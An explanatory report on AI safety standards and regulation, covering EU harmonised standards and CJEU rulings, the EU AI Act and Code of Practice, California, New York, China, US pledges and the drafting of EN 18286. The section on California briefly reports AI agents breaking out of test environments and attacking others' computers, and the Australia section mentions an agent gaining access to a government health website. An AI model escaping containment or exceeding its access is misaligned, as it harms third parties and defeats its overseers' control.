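# AI safety standards: how developers engage with regulators and what standards can specify

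## What is a safety standard, and when must a developer follow one?

An AI safety standard is a published document with agreed rules for building, testing or managing AI systems so that they cause less harm. Governments have begun to pass laws on AI, many of which state only broad duties, such as assessing risks and keeping them low. Standards supply the technical detail on how a company can meet those duties. The European Union has combined broad laws with detailed standards in this way since the 1980s for toys, building materials and many other goods, and it now applies much of the same legal framework to AI.

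The companies that matter most in this debate are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, though each law defines the category differently. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, so its developer cannot list every use in advance the way a kettle maker more or less can.

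Much of the evidence about the safety of such a model comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw when given certain tools and a few hours. The conditions are part of the result because the same model may do much better or worse with other tools or instructions.

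Several governments have set up institutes that run evaluations and publish guidance on them, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' guidance and benchmarks are not formal standards in the strict sense, but they often work much like them, as Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts.

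### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two of the main international standards bodies. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats this wording and adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This is harder to achieve for AI, whose leading products are a few months old, than for an established product such as toy paint.

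Some scholars use the word "standard" more widely, for any rules that an expert body lays down, including those of business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow sense matters for legal purposes because EU law attaches its consequences to the documents of recognised bodies. Nothing in Guide 2 makes a standard compulsory, and EU legislation defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", a definition that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) quotes in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024).

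A law differs on this point. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN that follows Guide 2, defines a regulation as a document of binding legislative rules that an authority adopts. It describes a code of practice as a document that recommends practices or procedures, and says that a code may itself be a standard. In EU law on AI, a code of practice is more specifically a set of commitments that developers may sign to help show that they comply, and it is drafted faster and less formally than a standard. The European Commission's published answers on AI standards treat codes and standards as similar tools but reserve one legal benefit, the presumption of conformity, for harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested to give technical detail to an EU law.

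A developer's own safety framework has the weakest legal connection. It describes which dangerous capabilities the developer tests its models for and what the developer will do when it finds them. No recognised body has approved the framework, and the developer can change it at any time unless a law or contract prevents this.

### Why companies adopt some standards unprompted

A railway company that lays track of a different gauge cannot run its trains on other companies' lines, so it has a strong reason to adopt the common gauge without being told to. Standard contract terms work in a similar way, by saving both sides a negotiation. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards of this sort need little incentive, because firms can see the wider market that compatibility opens to them.

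Companies have different incentives when a standard reduces harm to others. A factory that filters its smoke pays for the filter, but most of the benefit goes to people downwind. Roberts and Ziosi expect companies to adopt such standards only when regulation, reputation or commercial pressure gives them a reason. AI safety standards are mostly of this kind. Outside open-source development, one company's model seldom has to work with another's, so demand for compatibility standards has been low so far, and much of the standards work has focused on safety and ethics.

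The division is imperfect. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that several firms often build an AI product together, with one supplying data, another training the underlying model, and others adapting and deploying it. They need standards to settle who handles which function and what information they pass along the chain. Yoo argues that standards written for this purpose would also reduce many of the risks. This is plausible where the person harmed is a paying customer, who can ask for test results or switch to another supplier. It is much less plausible where that person has no contract with any of the firms, such as the victim of a cyberattack that a criminal carried out with the model's help.

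The limited evidence on adoption fits the more pessimistic view. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but that take-up of international AI standards was generally low. These are insiders' impressions, and no public dataset records which firms follow which standard.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

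The most direct way to make a standard mandatory is a law that orders companies to use it. The EU's chemicals regulation limits the nickel that earrings, watch straps and similar articles may release to 0.5 micrograms per square centimetre of surface per week, with a stricter limit for posts in pierced ears. Under the regulation, standards from CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, "shall be used as the test methods" for checking compliance with these limits. Sellers may not choose another test, so the CJEU called the nickel standard at issue "manifestly mandatory", although standards in general are not.

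Presumption of conformity is a gentler device that leaves companies free to ignore a standard but rewards those who follow it. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. The EU AI Act uses this presumption for systems it classes as high-risk. A company may still prove compliance in another way, such as with an individual expert report, but the CJEU accepted that the added cost and administrative trouble can make this difficult or even impossible, which may leave the company very little choice in practice but to follow the voluntary standard.

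Courts can give weight to a standard that no statute mentions. In common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what careful firms do. A judge may still find that a firm was careless even though it met the standard, or that it departed from the standard but took equally good precautions. A standard that an AI developer had no obligation to follow may therefore be used as evidence in a lawsuit years later.

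A buyer can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, so that a breach of the standard is a breach of the contract. Governments can do this when they buy goods or services, and insurers can make compliance a condition of cover. Where a few large buyers dominate a market, their demands for certification can change how a whole chain of suppliers behaves. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because the customers of a general-purpose model are spread over so many industries that no small group of them has as much influence.

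A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. But its exceptions are broad, and national rules still diverge.

### A toy under EN 71

Suppose a company wants to sell a painted wooden train for two-year-olds in the European Union. Its legal duty comes from *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), known as the Toy Safety Directive. Toys must not endanger the safety or health of users or third parties when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". An annex adds particular requirements on mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electrical properties, hygiene and radioactivity. The general duty is sensible, but a manufacturer cannot test a train against it because it does not specify how firmly the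 wheels must hold or how much of a given metal may come out of the paint.

The company can test its wooden train against EN 71, which CEN wrote as a series of parts. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025), a set of training slides with a contribution from Commission officials, lists them. The train falls under part 1 on mechanical and physical properties, part 2 on flammability and part 3 on the migration of certain elements out of the material. Finger paints and trampolines have separate parts, and a train with a motor would also fall under EN 62115, the standard for electric toys. The Commission published the current references in the Official Journal in April 2023 and amended the list in September 2025, so the presumption of conformity is available.

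The company can now choose whether to apply the published standards, which the officials' slides stress are not mandatory. If it applies them and they cover every relevant safety aspect of the train, it may carry out the conformity assessment (the procedure that shows whether a product meets the requirements) itself. If the standards leave a gap, or the company has applied them only in part, it must obtain an examination certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised for the purpose. The main practical attraction of EN 71 is that a manufacturer that follows it in full can do without the outside examiner.

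The manufacturer then draws up technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the train, and keeps the documents for ten years. Importers must make sure the manufacturer has done all this, and distributors must check for the mark and the safety information before selling the train.

The presumption that the train complies can be challenged. According to the CJEU, the challenger must show either that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard is not fit for purpose. If the problem is with the train, the European Union directive requires the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it as appropriate, and to inform the national authorities at once if it presents a risk. If the problem is with the standard, a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference in the Official Journal. That changes the recognised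 way of showing compliance, but the legal duty remains the same.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) will replace the directive. It entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will apply only from 1 August 2030, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The Commission plans to ask for new standards to go with it.

### What the EU's Court of Justice has decided

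A private association wrote the toy safety standard EN 71, which largely determines which toys reach the shops. Lawyers disputed for years whether such a standard is part of the law, until the Court of Justice answered the question in a case about building rubble.

The CJEU case *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction laid the floors on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, the building became unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court found that pyrite in the rock had caused the damage and that the rock failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, in particular on sulphur. It held Irish Asphalt in breach of contract. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the CJEU what legal status the standard had.

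The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. Its main reason was that the text of the standard determines whether a product is presumed to meet the legal requirements. It added that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, even though a private body writes the standard. The Court can therefore interpret such a standard, as it interprets legislation.

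The Court also limited what the presumption does for suppliers. Because the presumption exists to let products circulate freely in the EU, the Court reasoned, it does not oblige a national court in a contract dispute to treat the goods as of merchantable quality or fit for their purpose. Nor is that court bound by the standard on how or when the goods must have been tested. A supplier whose product complies may therefore still be liable to a buyer. The Court was interpreting a directive on construction products that aimed only to remove obstacles to trade, so the answer may differ under other EU laws.

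Standards bodies sell harmonised standards and depend on the income, but people might expect to read the standards for free if they are law. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of the nickel test and three parts of EN 71, which cover chemistry sets, other chemical toys and nitrosamines. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the CJEU overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that the rule of law requires free access to EU law, partly so that the people whom a law protects can check whether others obey it. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

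The scope of the ruling is disputed. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, reads it as a decision that harmonised standards should be available free of charge. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC insist in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that their copyright survives. Their position on copyright has some support, since the Court decided the case on public interest and never examined the applicants' argument that no copyright existed. But the broader reading looks stronger on access, because the Court relied on the legal effects of harmonised standards rather than on anything specific to toys or nickel. The Commission itself had complained during the case that the applicants' argument could apply to any harmonised standard.

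The same reasoning would cover a harmonised standard for AI once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. It does not obviously extend to standards without that legal effect, as the Court's Advocate General cautioned in her opinion. An outsider who wants to check whether a developer follows an ordinary international standard may still have to buy a copy.

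## Which AI safety standards and rules apply to developers now?

As of early December 2026, frontier developers face binding AI safety law in the European Union, California and China, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Australia has announced mandatory rules but does not expect to bring a bill to parliament before early 2027.

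The binding laws differ in where developers find the technical detail. The EU relies on standards and a code of practice, China on national standards, and California on a document that each developer writes for itself.

### EU law on high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). A provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system or model and supplies it under its own name.

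The EU AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Providers in both groups must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act does not define what level is appropriate for a recruitment tool.

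Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, developers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. EN 71 has the same legal effect for toys. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In spring 2026 it expected the first of them to appear that year. It will review each one before deciding whether to cite it.

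Under Article 41 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected. Following these specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. However, a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they leave less freedom than a harmonised standard does.

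Delays to the standards were a main reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, and no later than these dates. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin on schedule even if the standards are delayed again.

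The Omnibus postponed only part of the Act, and rules already in force stayed in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also prohibited more practices and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The delay to the EU's high-risk rules gives frontier developers little relief, because most of their EU duties come from the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models have some exemptions.

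The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, obtain access to a model, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

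Article 40 allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice currently serves in place of a standard. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as a "co-regulatory instrument" because the EU's AI Office led the drafting and many outside parties took part.

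The Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool at the start of August 2025. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but gets no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since it requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine.

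By September 2026 the European Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

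Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act even though it refused to sign the Code of Practice. Because it can't use the Code as a ready-made way to prove compliance, the Commission will have to judge whatever Meta offers instead.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

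A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarises such risk as events that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause theft or damage above $1 billion. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

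SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. For example, a company could write that it bases its risk management on the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and sets its own capability thresholds because no standard yet provides them.

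In California, a developer must also comply with the safety framework it publishes. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it has implemented the framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework therefore has legal force in California while it is in effect, although it is not legally binding elsewhere. But a developer with a vague framework has less to comply with than one with a precise framework.

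The reporting duty is also narrow. CalMatters notes that it covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Critics of the law want it to cover such incidents even when nobody is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. State lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53, so it too relies on a framework that the developer writes and publishes. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in general under California's law. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent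 audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

### China's pairing of rules and standards

China uses short binding measures and longer technical standards to regulate AI services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for keeping their training data and output lawful. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

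The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets out the basic security requirements for these services, including numerical tests of training data and answers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but a provider that needs to pass the security assessment has a strong reason to follow it.

The rules for labeling AI-generated content are a stronger form of the same arrangement. A binding measure has required the labels since September 2025, and GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard that took effect the same day, specifies how providers must apply them.

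Chinese providers therefore have more precise instructions than developers in California, but on a different subject. China's binding rules deal largely with prohibited content, personal data and discrimination. A government-backed framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

Federal policy on frontier models is based on an executive order and a pledge. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

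The order leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to the director of the National Security Agency, who uses a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered. If the order used a limit on training operations instead, the developer could work this out from public documents.

The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Although the testing is voluntary, the federal government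 does sometimes compel developers. The same report noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

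- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same question;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices themselves.

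Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet to review compliance.

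The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so unless a company finishes its standards early, its auditor will start work without an agreed text to audit against. The White House statement also doesn't commit the companies to a common set of minimum standards, so the six auditors could each be checking different things.

### The Paris call

Another group of governments and companies, along with four civil society organisations, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

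The developers of advanced models promised to disclose known capabilities, limitations and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, and set up ways to interrupt a system's operation. The signatories also plan a common framework for evaluations, with special attention to cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that they agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. This would help standards writers, who now have to compare results that each developer reports in its own way.

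Missing signatories limit what the Paris call can achieve. BetaKit reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined the talks, but their countries did not sign. The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, although the EU has the most detailed law on the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris call.

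### Plans for new law in Australia and California

Australia's current AI safety instruments are voluntary. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate safety requirements for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. It announced this alongside the results of a review into an OpenAI agent that had gained access to a government health website. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish safety and security frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

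The government calls the package the "Australian AI Standards", but these would be legislation, not documents from a standards body. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what is still undecided, including the definition of a frontier company, the content of an independent evaluation, the size of the penalties and the meaning of "rapidly". As of July, the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*.

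California may act sooner. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. This would reverse SB 53's approach of letting each developer choose its own standards.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state standards would refer to national and international ones, and that licensed auditors would test the models. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Officials could order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and could limit the use of AI to design new AI.

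Governor Newsom's AI safety bills for California are not yet law. His administration has drafted them and wants the legislature to pass them before he leaves office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

### Where one developer's duties overlap

| Regime | Who it covers | Main duties | Source of technical detail | Status and date |
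|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers on the EU market | Risk management, data quality, logs, human oversight | Harmonised standards, or common specifications as a fallback | Law; duties start 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation and copyright policy; evaluation and incident reports for systemic risk | Code of Practice, or other adequate means | Law since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
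| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | The developer's framework, which must address existing standards | Law since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer's framework | Law from 1 January 2027 |
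| China's generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Lawful data and output, security assessment, labels | National standards, some of them mandatory | Law since August 2023; labels since September 2025 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | Early government access for up to 30 days | Classified benchmarks | Voluntary; framework finalised August 2026 |
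| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, external auditor, board review | Standards that the companies will write | Pledge; milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Paris call | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups | Independent evaluation, warnings, means of shutdown | A common framework, still to come | Pledge since 9 November 2026 |
| Australian AI Standards | Frontier companies in Australia, not yet defined | Security, evaluation, rapid incident reports | Undecided | Plan; bill expected early 2027 |
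| California recommendations | Developers in California, details undecided | State baseline standards, outside testing, shutdown | State standards that refer to national and international ones | Plan; bills drafted |

How many of these regimes apply to a developer depends partly on how much computation it uses to train its model. For example, if a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and America, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the model falls below California's threshold. If the company trains its next model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it must also publish a framework under California's SB 53 and, from January, comply with New York's law. If it then builds and sells a recruitment tool based on that model, the EU's high-risk rules will apply to the tool from December 2027, in addition to the rules for the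 model.

Much of this is duplication that a company can manage. It can use one suitably drafted safety framework for the EU Code and the California and New York laws. But signatories to the Code send their frameworks to the AI Office, while the state laws require companies to publish theirs.

Incident reports are harder to combine. For an incident that causes a death, the Code allows ten days for the first report, New York allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the definitions of an incident also differ, a company may have to report an event to one authority but not another. A cautious developer will probably prepare for the shortest deadline and the widest definition.

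A developer can cite ISO/IEC 42001 in its California framework as an international standard it follows. But the European Commission has found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and it has asked for a separate European standard. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore have to redo some of the work for its high-risk products in Europe.

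Federal secrecy could conflict with state disclosure rules. A developer that takes part in the federal testing scheme may receive classified findings about its model's cyber capabilities, while California's SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. SB 53 allows redactions to protect national security or comply with federal law, so the developer can meet both obligations. However, the public may see less of the assessment for the risks the government considers greatest.

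The most serious dispute is over whether states may regulate frontier AI at all. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), a December 2025 executive order, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, reports that the department then intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and the Colorado case does not concern frontier safety. Developers must therefore still comply with SB 53 and prepare for the RAISE Act unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

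## How is an AI standard written, and can it keep pace with the models?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems largely because the standards that should explain them were not ready. A European committee, JTC 21, is writing those standards. By early December 2026, the Commission had cited only one of them, EN 18286, in the Official Journal. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures that keep a provider's AI systems in line with the AI Act. The citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period.

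### How JTC 21 drafts a standard

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint technical committee on AI, in 2021. The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. But the EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024, so the committee began drafting technical details while legislators were still changing the law.

Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, including businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials. Most participants join through their national standards body, which forms its own committee and agrees on a national position. Luxembourg's committee had 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a government data sheet.

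Experts write the text in JTC 21's working groups. Portail Qualité lists five, covering subjects including engineering, cybersecurity and "operational aspects". Staff from the Commission's AI Office also take part and assess throughout whether the drafts meet the Commission's request. The Commission later decides whether to cite the finished standard, so these early assessments should make a refusal less likely.

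The committee could have relied more on international standards. It plans to adopt some of them, but in 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a partner organisation of the committee. Joint development would not necessarily have been faster. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the quality management draft overtook a logging standard that JTC 21 shares with ISO and IEC. Luxembourg's list still showed the logging standard as unfinished in July 2026.

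JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. According to the slides, this was because the standards are complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

The Commission revised its request in June 2025, but sources disagree about the new deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while the slides give August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the slides are from September 2025 and show the deadline as upcoming. The committee missed both dates for most of the standards.

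### Public enquiry and the final vote

When a working group has finished a draft, CEN sends it to its members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, for a public enquiry. Any interested party in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). The national bodies also vote on the draft. Normally, the working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote on the final text. Every member must then adopt the published standard nationally without changing it.

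The enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith notes that 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment, including ETUC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

Two weeks before the enquiry opened, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had agreed to shorten the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the measures exceptional and temporary. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the formal vote. Immediately after publication, JTC 21 starts preparing the next version of the standard, in which it addresses the comments.

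The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026.

Several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The accelerated drafts, which the boards had assigned to fewer people, deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where CMS says agreement was proving particularly difficult.

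CEN and CENELEC replied that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The enquiry is still a safeguard, but a weaker one than before. If comments can change only the next version, a faulty clause may take legal effect in the current one. To prevent this, a national body has to vote against the whole draft at the enquiry.

It is unclear whether EN 18286 itself skipped the formal vote. The standard's entry in an online catalogue, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026, almost five months after the enquiry closed. This could refer to a second vote or be the catalogue's usual label for any approval.

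### The Commission has cited EN 18286

EN 18286 now has special legal status, although some sources that describe the position before October suggest otherwise. The catalogue entry lists it as "Not Harmonized", and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) expected it to be cited "later in 2026".

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. The Commission then cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms. The Commission's final step took about three months.

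Providers that follow EN 18286 are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. Providers have more than a year to set one up before the first high-risk duties start in December 2027. But the presumption does not cover the Act's separate requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards for those were still in development in October 2026.

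### The risk management standard is still a draft

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is further behind and still a draft, as the "pr" indicates. The German standards body DIN says the project began on 9 April 2024, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version for public enquiry, appeared in May 2026. Drafting alone took about as long as the Commission had originally allowed for all the standards together.

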